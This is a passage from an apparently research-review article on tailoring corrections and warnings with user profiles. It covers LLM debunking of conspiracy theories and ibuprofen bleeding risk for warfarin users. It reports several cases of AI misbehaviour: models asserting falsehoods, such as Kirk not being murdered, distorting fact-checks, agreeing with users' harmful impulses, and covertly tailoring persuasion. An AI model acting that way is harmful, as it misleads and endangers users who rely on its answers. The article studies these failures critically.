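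An analysis of the AI's messages also can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of good evidence. A language model scored the AI's opening messages on 16 strategies, which the researchers grouped into five families. The "facts and evidence" family was most strongly associated with belief change, with a one-standard-deviation increase in its score going with a further fall in belief of about 4.9 points. But this family consists of rebutting the participant's specific claims with contrary evidence, other explanations and flaws in their logic, so the score rises with both the quality of the evidence and its fit to the person.

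The plain-statement version answers one objection to the 2024 results. The statement people rated often included their own evidence for the theory, so someone who learned that a photograph was fake might have lowered their rating while still believing the theory. Belief fell by 13.3 points even when the statement left out that evidence, so people weren't only conceding details.

### Conversations against a list of facts

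*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing tailored corrections with generic ones. It reports one experiment run in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and another run after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses cover 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views about the event.

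Half of the participants had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini aimed at reducing their belief. A quarter read 15 fact-checked pieces of information about the event, with citations. The rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The tailored conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump experiment (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 9.7) and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment (3.4 to 9.5). Compared with the debate about pets, it lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more, respectively. The list therefore lowered belief by only about a point more than the debate about pets did.

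This is weaker evidence for tailoring than it looks, because the list and the conversation differed in other ways. The list did not respond to anyone's reasons or give people a chance to reply. It also set out the known facts about the event and left readers to work out what they meant for their theory, whereas the AI was instructed to talk them out of it. A fair comparison would have used a generic correction that argued against the common theories.

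In *Just the Facts*, replacing the conversation with a single message reduced the effect by 21%. If the same is true here, the back-and-forth accounts for about 1.5 points of the advantage over the list, and tailoring and arguing account for the remaining 4 to 5 points in unknown proportions. This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that a result about long-established theories also holds for events a week old.

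The size of the advantage depends on which question people answered. The figures of 5.6 and 6.5 points come from ratings of each participant's own theory. All participants also rated the same statement, that there was a cover-up or conspiracy surrounding the event. For that statement, the conversation's advantage over the list was 5.9 points in the Kirk experiment but 3.2 in the Trump experiment, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. The conversation had no clear advantage over the list in either experiment on trust in the official explanation.

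A correction aimed at someone's own version of a theory will naturally have its largest effect on answers about that version. PsyPost describes a similar pattern in a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, in which debunking had larger effects when it directly addressed the beliefs researchers then measured. If someone gives up one story about a shooting but still thinks officials are hiding the truth, their views have changed less than their rating of that story suggests.

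Dropouts add some uncertainty. In the Trump experiment, 32 people abandoned the debunking conversation and nobody abandoned the list. The main analysis assumes the dropouts' beliefs did not change. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about them, the conversation still outperforms the list in the Kirk experiment, but its advantage in the Trump experiment could be zero.

The list also had an advantage that belief ratings do not measure, because a human editor can check a generic text once for everybody. Nobody checks a reply written for one person before that person reads it, and in 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered.

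The Trump experiment gives some support to the idea that answering people's reasons matters. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the AI had few facts to offer. It relied less on evidence than debunking conversations about older theories did, and more on asking questions and arguing for caution when little is known. It could explain to a suspicious participant, for instance, that missing information is not itself evidence of a cover-up. Such a reply can weaken a person's reason without adding any new fact about the event. But a generic message could have made the same point, and nobody tested one.

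### Adding values and demographics

Two other studies tailored corrections to people's personal characteristics, either in addition to or instead of their reasons for believing something. People, not models, judged the corrections in both studies.

*Dialogues on Democracy* tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In one version, GPT-4 Turbo answered the particular claim each person had made. In another, it also had a summary of the person's values and was prompted to work them into its arguments without making it obvious that it had this information (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*). A comparison group talked to a model that called the claim false but could not use evidence or reasoning.

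In the first experiment, the version that answered people's claims lowered their certainty by 4.1 points more than the bare statement did. The version that also used their values lowered it by 2.2 points more than the bare statement, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two tailored versions did not differ significantly either. The study therefore found no evidence that appealing to values improves a correction that already answers a person's reasons, but it could have missed an effect of a few points in either direction.

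The second experiment found a difference of 4.4 points between the claim-by-claim version and an unrelated conversation. The bare statement made no difference to certainty. Neither experiment included a generic factual correction, and even the model that gave the bare statement had read what the participant believed. Like *Just the Facts*, the study shows that evidence matters when the AI has been told what the person believes.

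These effects are much smaller than the 10.6 points that Costello and colleagues found in 2024 for political conspiracy theories about the same election. The participants came from Lucid, a survey panel whose members tend to be less attentive, and half of them were 59 or older. Such differences between studies can easily obscure a tailoring effect of a few points, so we learn very little by comparing a tailored correction in one study with a generic correction in another.

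*MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tested both generic corrections and corrections tailored to demographics. Participants saw five headlines in a simulated social media feed and could open a pop-up that labeled each one true or false, with an explanation by GPT-4. The generic prompt was for a short explanation, and the personalized prompt was for one that would appeal to a reader of a certain age, gender, race, education and political ideology. One headline claimed that special forces had arrested Anthony Fauci, the former US health official. For a young, conservative, white man without much education, GPT-4's explanation included "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate." The explanation could not address why that reader might have believed the headline, because the prompt didn't include any reasons for believing it.

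People rated personalized explanations slightly more helpful than generic ones when the explanations matched at least two of their five characteristics (2.90 against 2.71 on a four-point scale). In a separate test with 157 people, those who saw matching explanations judged 85.9% of headlines correctly, compared with 76.7% in the other group. That would be a large benefit if the other group had read generic explanations.

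But the paper describes that group inconsistently, as "non-personalized" in the results section and as receiving explanations personalized for the wrong kind of reader in the introduction. The second description seems more likely, because people who read generic GPT-4 explanations in the study's first phase judged 93.9% of headlines correctly. If so, the 9-point gap mainly shows that an explanation written for somebody else can put readers off. The personalized explanations may have been no better than generic ones.

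The pop-up always showed the correct label, so a reader could score well by trusting it. A student who reviewed GPT-4's generic explanations found faulty reasoning in 24% of them, even though GPT-4 had the right answer when it wrote them. In an ordinary chat, a user might believe the right conclusion for a wrong reason and later be easily talked out of it.

There is also little evidence that tailored debunking works better for some demographic groups than others. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, its effect did not vary significantly with age, education, religiosity or party. It was 8.3 points larger for women than for men, but no such difference appeared in the first experiment or in either of the 2024 experiments, so it was probably noise and a poor reason to tailor corrections to gender. These experiments don't rule out that different groups need different messages, because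 everyone received the same general approach. Experiments in which language models score debunking messages matched to personality can't settle that either, because the messages aren't tested on people who hold the beliefs being corrected.

### Do people's own reasons make the difference?

The gain of 0.43 points in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measures the benefit of having a profile when the conversation starts. The models without a profile could also respond to people's reasons, so the result does not show that reasons matter little. After one or two turns, an assistant that started without a profile may have nearly as much information about the person as one that started with it.

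Two explanations fit the results so far. Responding to people's own reasons for a belief may be highly effective, in which case any decent conversation already does it. Or a good set of facts may work on almost everyone, so tailoring them adds little. Under either explanation, a stored profile is of little use for correcting beliefs. If the first is right, fixed texts such as leaflets and notes under social media posts will always be much less effective than a conversation, whereas if the second is right, a well-written one could do almost as well.

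Which explanation is right may depend on how much people's reasons vary. Suppose rebutting a reason a person holds lowers their belief by 10 points, and rebutting one they do not hold lowers it by 2. A tailored correction would then lower belief by 10 points. A generic leaflet that covers the reasons of 95% of believers would lower it by 9.6 points on average (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2), so tailoring would add only 0.4. If the leaflet covered the reasons of 40% of believers, it would lower belief by 5.2 points on average, and tailoring would add 4.8.

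Many political opinions probably rest on a few familiar arguments, so they are close to the first case. By contrast, a week after a shooting, people may base their theories on anything from a video clip to a half-remembered rumor, and nobody has had time to compile the common objections. This difference could explain why knowing people's reasons in advance added so little in politics, while a tailored conversation easily beat a list of facts about breaking events. That is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in many other ways.

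Worries about vaccines could fall in either category. The user in case B thinks the developers rushed a vaccine, which is a common worry that a good generic page probably answers. A user whose cousin fell ill two days after an injection has a reason that no leaflet covers in detail. Researchers could test the guess without a new experiment by sorting the thousands of explanations they have already collected and counting how many a short list of answers would cover.

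### A test that would separate tailoring from facts

Both *Just the Facts* and the study of breaking events call for experiments that vary the degree of tailoring. A suitable design would recruit many people who believe the same theory, ask each of them for their reasons, and give each person one of three messages:

- a rebuttal of the theory, written without seeing anybody's reasons
- a rebuttal of that person's own reasons
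- a rebuttal of reasons that another believer in the same theory gave

The same model would write all three messages at equal length and with a similar number of factual claims, and fact-checkers would compare their accuracy. The second and third messages would be equally detailed and argumentative and would differ only in whose reasons they answered, so any difference in their effects would come from how well the message fit the person. Comparing the first and third would show whether answering the wrong reasons is worse than answering none in particular.

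A second part would test conversations. Some participants would talk to an AI that had read their reasons beforehand, and others to an AI that knew only which theory they believed. For a third group, the AI would work through a fixed series of points and answer only requests for clarification. If the first two groups changed their minds equally and the third changed less, that would suggest that answering people's reasons matters and that an assistant can learn those reasons during the conversation. All participants should rate both a standard statement of the theory and their own version, so that the choice of question does not favor the tailored message. They should rate both again two months later.

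The number of participants needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. In *Just the Facts*, groups of about 350 were large enough to reliably detect a 4.6-point difference. By the inverse-square rule for sample sizes, detecting 2 points would take about 1,850 people per group, or 5,550 for the three messages. Detecting 1 point would take about 7,400 per group. The largest political persuasion experiments had more than 42,000 participants, so even a study designed to detect 1 point is feasible.

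If rebutting a person's own reasons worked 4 or 5 points better than rebutting someone else's, assistants would do well to ask people why they believe something before correcting them. If the difference were less than a point, a generic correction that experts had checked in advance would be nearly as effective and much less likely to contain a new mistake.

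## When does a warning need to know who it is for?

An assistant needs to know who it is warning when the same act is dangerous for one person and almost harmless for another. Corrections rarely raise this problem. Whether developers skipped a vaccine trial does not depend on who is asking, so facts about the user can change only how well the correction works. But the warning "ibuprofen is dangerous for you" is true only for some people, so a user profile can make it more accurate as well as more persuasive.

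Many warnings apply to everybody. Mixing bleach with ammonia produces a toxic gas no matter who does it, so an assistant has no reason to consult a profile before giving that warning.

### The risk figures for case A

For most people, ibuprofen adds a small risk of bleeding. *What do we know about communicating risk?* uses a background rate of 2.2 stomach or gut bleeds per 1,000 patients a year, which ibuprofen multiplies by about 1.9. That adds roughly 2 bleeds per 1,000 people who take it for a year. About a tenth of such bleeds are fatal, so the drug causes about one extra death per 5,000 people.

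The user in case A, who takes warfarin, starts from a much higher bleeding rate. *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025) followed 51,794 Danish patients who began taking anticoagulants, the group of blood thinners that includes warfarin, after a blood clot. Hospitals diagnosed 35 bleeds per 1,000 people a year when patients were not taking anti-inflammatory painkillers and 63 when they were. The bleeding rate with ibuprofen was 1.79 times the rate without any of these painkillers.

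The table applies that ratio to the Danish baseline. The weekly figures divide the annual ones by 52.

| | No anticoagulant | On an anticoagulant |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds per 1,000 people a year without ibuprofen | 2.2 | 35 |
| Bleeds per 1,000 people a year with ibuprofen | 4.2 | 63 |
| Extra bleeds per 1,000 people a year | 2 | 28 |
| Chance of an extra bleed from one week's use | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

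Ibuprofen nearly doubles the rate in both columns. A generic warning that it "nearly doubles your risk of bleeding" would therefore be true for both users, but they couldn't tell from it how much danger they are in.

Part of the gap arises because the studies counted different kinds of bleeding. The figures for people not taking an anticoagulant cover only bleeding in the stomach and gut, while the Danish figures cover bleeding anywhere in the body. But even if only a third of the 28 extra bleeds were in the stomach or gut, the extra risk would be more than four times as high for the person on an anticoagulant.

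Other estimates give different numbers but still show a gap between people who take anticoagulants and people who don't. Schmidt (2025), in *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs in anticoagulated patients with atrial fibrillation*, studied 114,119 people who took anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat. Painkillers of this type raised the bleeding rate by 46% among those on warfarin. Applied to the whole group's baseline of 39 bleeds per 1,000 people a year, that is about 18 extra bleeds. For people not taking an anticoagulant, Tawfik, Gomez-Lumbreras and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs and Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding*, pooled 25 studies and found that ibuprofen multiplied the odds of a stomach or gut bleed by 2.28. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* uses a lower background rate, about 1 per 1,000 a year. Different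 combinations of these figures give 1 to 3 extra bleeds per 1,000 people a year.

Nobody assigned painkillers at random in the two anticoagulant studies, and people who need a painkiller may already be sicker, which would exaggerate the drug's effect. But people take about half of their over-the-counter painkillers of this type without a prescription, so some periods counted as painkiller-free probably weren't. Bleeding is also most common soon after someone starts the painkiller, so the weekly figures may be too low for a first course.

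The combination is not rare. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants, COX-2–Selective NSAIDs, and Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation* identified 30,240 patients in the UK and Quebec who had started taking a newer anticoagulant and an anti-inflammatory painkiller together.

### What the two warnings tell each user

A user on warfarin who reads a generic warning has to know that warfarin is a blood thinner and then find blood thinners in a list of risk groups. A tailored warning names warfarin, so the user doesn't have to do either.

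For a healthy user, the generic warning is accurate but mostly irrelevant. A tailored answer could leave it out, but the assistant would then be assuming that the user takes no blood thinner because the profile doesn't list one. The user may have started one yesterday or never mentioned it. Asking "Do you take a blood thinner?" would be safer and would not require a stored profile.

### The cost of needless warnings

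Giving every warning to everyone has a drawback, because people learn to ignore warnings that never seem to apply to them. Doctors dismiss many of the drug-interaction alerts in their prescribing software for this reason. Ordinary users can learn to ignore ibuprofen warnings in the same way. *A clinical and safety review of paracetamol and ibuprofen in children* reports that adults taking low doses have stomach symptoms about as often as people on a placebo. A healthy person who skips the label will therefore usually feel fine and have less reason to read the next one.

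Suppose 1,000 users ask about ibuprofen and 20 of them take an anticoagulant. If the assistant gives everyone a generic warning and 60% of the people at risk heed it, the warning protects 12 people, and 980 people read a warning that doesn't apply to them. Now suppose the assistant warns only the users whose profile shows an anticoagulant, and 80% of them heed the more specific message. If it acts on two-thirds of what it has stored, about the best rate in the tests by Feng and colleagues, it would warn roughly 13 of the 20 and protect about 11, one fewer than with the generic warning.

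If the assistant gives the tailored warning where it recognizes the risk and the generic one everywhere else, it protects about 15 people, more than either warning does alone. If fatigue halves attention to the generic warning, the combination still protects about 13, while the generic warning alone protects 6. The percentages are invented, but the comparison shows why a profile is more useful for adding a specific warning than for deciding who can go without one.

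### Do tailored messages change what people do?

Health researchers have tested tailored messages for decades, though mostly to encourage actions such as exercising or attending a screening. The gains are usually small. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier meta-analyses, including those by Noar and colleagues (2007), Krebs and colleagues (2010) and Lustria and colleagues (2013), mostly found average effects below r = .10. An r of .10 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.2 in a comparison of two equal groups.

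A small average effect can still matter in medicine. The meta-analysis by Krebs and colleagues covered 88 studies and 106,243 people. As *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* summarizes it, 56% of women who received computer-tailored messages kept up with mammograms, compared with 50% in the control groups. That is one more woman screened for every 17 who got the messages. *How lay health workers tailor in effective health behaviour change interventions* cites a review in which smokers given tailored stop-smoking materials were 1.28 times as likely to quit as those in the comparison group. If 5 in 100 smokers would otherwise quit, about 6.4 would quit with tailored materials. But the comparison group included smokers who received no materials, so some of the benefit may come from receiving any materials at all, tailored or not.

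Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023) found in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* that few studies of tailored exercise messages had focused on people with chronic illnesses. Yet these people may have the most to gain from a tailored warning.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found a larger average effect, r = .20 or a d of about 0.4, in a meta-analysis of 702 experiments that matched messages to people's goals, needs or values. This seems to favor tailoring to traits, but the effect was largest when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives, when the experimenters had induced the motive, and when they matched the message to the situation instead of the individual. None of these conditions holds for an assistant that works from a stored profile and could have sent a generic message instead. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*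 (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) later measured the benefit of matching and the harm of mismatching separately. Political mismatches, such as an appeal to conservative values sent to a liberal, reduced persuasion more than matches increased it.

In *Nudge me right*, Peer, Egelman and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach to passwords. They measured people's decision-making styles and used them to choose which of several prompts to show someone creating a password. In two large online studies, the personalized prompts were up to four times as effective as giving everyone the same one. This is tailoring to traits, since a weak password is a risk whatever the owner's decision-making style. Passwords are an unusually favorable case, because a program can measure their strength immediately and nearly everyone wants their account to be safe. A security warning can also depend on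 circumstances, since a message impersonating a bank mainly threatens that bank's customers.

### Behavior and informed choice

A warning can succeed without changing what the user does. If the user in case A learns about the bleeding risk, asks a pharmacist and still takes ibuprofen for two days, the warning has helped them make an informed choice. Researchers who measure only compliance would count that warning as a failure. They would count a frightening message as a success if it made a healthy user give up a painkiller that suited them, even if the user learned nothing from it.

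*Personalised risk communication for informed decision making about taking screening tests* (Edwards, Naik and colleagues, 2013) reviewed trials that gave people estimates of their own risk, mainly for breast and bowel cancer. It found weak evidence that such estimates increase screening, and could not determine whether any increase reflected informed choices. A summary for family doctors, *The Impact of Personalized Risk Communication on Screening Decisions*, is more positive, concluding that individual risk estimates will improve patients' knowledge and help them make informed decisions.

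A later review, *Effect of interventions incorporating personalised cancer risk information on intentions and behaviour*, found that personalised risk information had no effect in five of the eight studies that measured whether people intended to be screened. In one trial, 67% of women who were told by telephone about their lifetime risk of cancer were keeping up with mammograms a month later, compared with 68% of those who got no call.

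People may also understand the numbers without changing their plans. In two UK studies of bowel cancer screening, *The impact of information about different absolute benefits and harms on intention* varied the benefits and harms described to participants, and most people's intentions stayed the same. The scenarios were imaginary, however, and many participants had probably already made up their minds, since 70% knew about the national screening program.

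These results are disappointing only if the purpose was to raise attendance. Some people will learn from an honest personal estimate that their risk is lower than they feared, and they may reasonably decide to do less. For an assistant, a better measure of a tailored warning would be whether users can say afterward what the danger is and how likely it is to affect them.

### Can assistants use what they know about a user?

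Early tests found that models often ignored a user's circumstances even when the prompt stated them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 18 language models by giving them a user profile and a request that would be harmless from most people but risky from that user. One example was a person with depression asking how much of a sleeping pill would be dangerous. On average, the models refused 18.6% of the risky requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 63.8%, and GPT-4o mini refused only 7.4%.

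The models that protected users more were also less helpful when the same requests came from a profile without the risk factor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fulfilled 69.5% of these requests, and GPT-4o mini fulfilled 91.8%. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list what it should avoid for the user before answering raised its safety score to 83.5% and its helpfulness to 74.6%, so at least some of the trade-off came from poor use of the profile.

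These scores are weak evidence about warnings, because the test counted only a refusal as safe. An assistant that told the user on warfarin about the bleeding risk and suggested asking a pharmacist could have failed. Some profiles listed criminal convictions, and the test counted it as safe when a model refused to tell a person convicted of arson how to start a fire quickly. Such a refusal is meant to protect other people from the user, not to warn the user.

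In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) scored the safety of advice instead of counting refusals. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money without knowing who had asked. Another model then rated each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user described in a profile written by someone who worked in health care or financial advice. Adding the profile lowered the rating of the same answers from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, such as people with several health or money problems. For users with few vulnerabilities, the rating stayed the same or rose slightly.

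In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to the question. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would mention, because the two lists were nearly the same. Users seem to know which facts matter, but five facts do not fully describe a user's situation.

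A fuller profile helped more in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues. They wrote 14,000 scenarios in areas such as health, money and relationships, and gave six models the question either alone or with ten facts about the user, including age, mental health and any history of self-harm. The average safety rating rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5 when the models had the facts. That overstates the gain in safety, because the rating combined sensitivity to risk with empathy and with how well the answer fit the user, and a model can hardly fit its answer to a user it knows nothing about.

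Wu and colleagues also built a system that asked the user for the most useful facts before answering. It asked 2.7 questions on average and improved safety ratings by up to 31.6% over the same models without it, compared with 43.2% when the models were given the full profile. An assistant can therefore get much of the benefit without storing a profile of the user, if the user is willing to answer.

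A stored profile creates risks when the assistant recalls the wrong part of it. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes "contraindication blindness", in which an assistant remembers that a drug worked before but fails to check what else the user takes now. Its example is a user who says ibuprofen has always cured their migraines. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), an assistant that remembered patients' histories answered 87 questions where a mistake could be dangerous. It gave safe answers to 78.6% of those about over-the-counter medicines and 70.6% of those that might call for emergency care. The results cover only one system and five patients, so they illustrate the risk more than they measure it.

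Some test designers now treat a generic caution as second best. The scoring guide of *PatientAgentBench* (2026) rates an answer "Poor" if it misses an obvious risk factor in the patient's profile. To earn "Good", the assistant must look up the patient's own medicines and allergies before giving guidance, not just mention such risks in general.

### Missed risks in real conversations

The best evidence on how often this matters comes from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which collected 15,555 health conversations with ChatGPT from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their chat histories. In 5,657 of these conversations, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier chat. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated ChatGPT's answers in those conversations twice, first without a profile of the user drawn from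 the earlier chats, then with one.

Giving the judge the user's profile raised the share of conversations rated high-risk from 29.3% to 44.4% in India, from 26.1% to 42.7% in Brazil, from 38.3% to 51.8% in Nigeria and from 36.5% to 51.1% in Pakistan. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe became high-risk, while only 5.6–9.9% of those first rated high-risk were cleared. Per 1,000 Indian conversations, the profile exposed about 180 hidden risks and removed about 30 false alarms.

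The high-risk share rose most in conversations about fitness, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Harmless-sounding advice on fasting or lifting weights can be dangerous for a reader with an eating disorder or a recent surgical wound.

These figures probably overstate the danger. A judge that rates the safety of advice just after reading a list of the user's illnesses is likely to look for risks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could test for this by giving the judge a different user's profile. If the ratings fell just as far, the judge would be reacting to the mention of illness rather than to a real conflict between the user's illnesses and the advice. The ratings also measure risk, not injuries, and no clinicians checked them.

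The profile also contained everything the user had revealed before, which may be more than ChatGPT had in its prompt at the time, so the study shows what an assistant with a good memory could have noticed. In all four countries, the share of high-risk answers rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although it then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. We therefore can't assume that newer models will fix the problem by themselves.

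### Users in distress and children

How sure an assistant should be before it gives a warning depends on how much worse it is to miss a warning than to give a needless one. If a missed warning is 1,000 times as bad, the assistant should warn whenever the chance that the user is at risk exceeds 1 in 1,001. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 11.

For questions about a lethal dose, the first ratio is closer to the truth. A user whose profile shows no sign of depression may still be in danger, and an assistant cannot be 99.9% sure otherwise, so it should give everyone who asks some basic protection, such as a way to reach help. The profile matters more for questions that sound ordinary. Wu and colleagues give the example of a sympathetic reply that comforts one user but has a fatal result for another who is already suicidal.

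Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that conversations about emotional wellbeing were among the most sensitive to context. In India, the share rated high-risk rose from 40.7% to 61.7% when the judge knew the user's history. In the high-risk conversations they read closely, ChatGPT sometimes agreed with a user's harmful impulses, or acted as a companion during a crisis instead of suggesting professional help.

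Needless warnings also do harm. A person who mentions feeling low after a breakup and gets a crisis number in reply may feel dismissed and stop talking, and the assistant then can't notice if things get worse. An assistant that remembers an episode of depression can give such replies more often, even long after the episode has ended. Asking how the person is doing now can reduce both needless and missed warnings.

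There is less evidence about children. *CASTLE* (2026), which tested how safely models respond to students, found that adding a student's profile improved average safety scores in all 15 areas of risk, though no model scored perfectly in any of them. The profiles included personality and emotion as well as education and background, so the averages don't show how much an assistant needs to know beyond the student's age and situation, and some warnings, such as an age limit on a medicine, require only the age.

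Children also depend on warnings addressed to someone else. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that only 46–64% of the health conversations were about the user's own health, and that in Nigeria 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease. If a mother who takes warfarin asks how much ibuprofen to give her son, a warning about warfarin is useless. The assistant needs his age and weight, which her profile may not contain.

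## How can tailoring make a correction or warning worse?

Tailoring can damage an otherwise sound message. The assistant may change the facts while adjusting the tone, use an inaccurate profile, give some groups worse answers, or agree with a user it should correct. Over time, users may also come to rely too much on the assistant. Most of the evidence comes from tests of models, not people, and some proposed remedies are untested.

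### Changes to the facts

An assistant that rewrites a correction to suit someone's personality can change what the correction claims. In *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 933 verdicts from the British fact-checker Full Fact. The model wrote a version of each verdict for each of 32 personality profiles, which combined high or low extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They told it to adjust the tone, emotional appeal and emphasis "without altering the factual content".

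One verdict corrected a claim that Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had said he didn't need the vaccine because he was healthy. According to the verdict, this was a misquote. Bourla had said he did not want to take the vaccine ahead of more vulnerable people, and he "has since been double vaccinated". For a reader who was extroverted, agreeable, unconscientious, emotionally stable and closed to new experience, the model wrote that Bourla had received both doses and "shown full confidence in the vaccine his company helped develop".

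The original statement describes something Bourla did, and the new one describes his state of mind. Getting two doses is some evidence of confidence, but a chief executive might also get vaccinated to reassure customers. Nothing in the verdict supports the word "full". A reader who distrusts Pfizer could fairly object to that sentence and then dismiss the rest of the correction, even though its main point is right.

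The rewritten version also leaves out the main point, that the claim misquotes Bourla. None of the 32 versions uses the word "misquote", and only about half explain that the claim takes Bourla's words out of context or gives only part of them. Six of the eight versions for introverted, antagonistic readers include such an explanation, compared with one of the eight for extroverted, agreeable readers. A correction has to contradict something, so we would expect this pattern if the model avoided contradicting people described as agreeable. But these are single drafts about one claim, so the pattern could be chance.

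We don't know how many of the 29,856 rewritten verdicts changed a fact. Dell'Oglio and colleagues measured persuasiveness, using language models playing the 32 personalities as judges. The judges saw the claim and the verdict but not the full fact-check, so they couldn't spot additions. They preferred messages written for their own personality, but they also rated messages written for other personalities above the original verdict, so some of the apparent benefit came from rewriting rather than tailoring. The prompt also asked for more persuasive verdicts, and in political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

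A user's history can distort an answer even when nobody asks the model to persuade. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated lessons in which small language models played students and larger ones played teachers. The students asked about facts they had got wrong on their own. When the teacher's prompt included items from a user's history, the students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average than with an ordinary teacher. Human learners might notice an odd answer or look elsewhere, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on people.

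Sun and colleagues also tested a remedy that uses a small trained classifier to estimate, from the model's internal activity, whether the user's history is interfering with a factual answer. If the estimated risk is high, the system subtracts the change that the history caused in that activity, so the model processes the question much as if it had never seen the history. It makes a gentler adjustment when the risk is low. The remedy raised the simulated students' accuracy by 7.0%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

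The remedy can make an assistant worse at questions that do depend on the user's history. In one setup, only removing the history's influence cut the share of correct answers to such questions from 47.2% to 37.6%, while combining removal with a gentler adjustment kept it at 46.4%. Both versions require access to the model's internal activity, which in practice only the developer has. A simpler approach would be to settle the facts without the profile, use the profile only for the wording, and then compare the reworded answer with the original. The comparison matters because the error about Bourla arose during rewording.

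### Wrong profiles

A message can also be tailored to the wrong person. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Participants read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were written for the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were written for a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post aimed at a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

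In the first experiment, the posts written for the wrong profile reduced donations, and the matched posts had no significant advantage over the generic ones. In the second, the matched posts increased donations. Participants gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus to a matched post, compared with 11.1% to a generic one and 11.0% to a mismatched one.

The ratings were more consistent, with people in both experiments finding GPT-4.5's mismatched posts less persuasive than its generic ones. In the second, the averages on a seven-point scale were 4.55 for mismatched posts, 4.94 for generic posts and 4.93 for matched posts. By this measure, tailoring didn't help even when the profile was right, and it made posts less persuasive when the profile was wrong. Mismatching made no clear difference to the ratings of human-written posts, perhaps because the human writers followed the profiles less thoroughly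 than GPT-4.5 did.

These ratings also give reason to distrust language models as judges of tailored messages. The model judges used by Dell'Oglio and colleagues preferred mismatched messages to generic ones, while people preferred the generic ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a similar bias in automatic judges, which chose answers that drew on a person's memories substantially more often than the person chose them.

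Caffier and colleagues reversed nearly every characteristic in the profile, while a real profile is more likely to contain one or two mistakes. But one mistake can be enough to make a warning worse. If a woman asks about her father's warfarin and the assistant records the medicine as hers, she will get warnings she doesn't need. If she takes warfarin herself and the assistant attributes it to her father, she may miss a warning that could prevent a bleed. Asking her who takes the medicine would catch both mistakes. The donation experiments did not test a remedy, but Wu and colleagues' system, which questions users before answering, shows that a few questions can replace much of a stored profile.

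Even when the assistant has the user's demographic group right, its answer can depend on how it got that information. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,666 questions and writing tasks on subjects such as health, law and salaries. They indicated the user's gender, ethnicity or age in six ways: a name typical of the group or an explicit statement, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and earlier conversations written by either real people or a language model.

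Weeber and colleagues compared groups across 24 combinations of task and characteristic. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences in one combination, real people's conversations in nine, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. In an example about health advice, Gemma 3 answered "yes" when it had no information about the user. It answered "no" to all users who stated their gender. When it had only a name, it answered "yes" for a typically male name and "no" for the others.

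Most answers changed much less than this. Across all tasks, results from different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 would mean the cue made no difference to the ranking. The correlations were lowest, at 0.73 to 0.90, when the models judged whether medical claims were true, the task closest to correcting a health belief.

Weeber and colleagues recommend testing models with several cues to a user's group. A paired-profile test, which puts the same question to an assistant under different user profiles, may find differences that ordinary users seldom encounter if it states the group outright. If it uses only names, it may miss differences that real conversations produce.

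### Poorer answers for some groups

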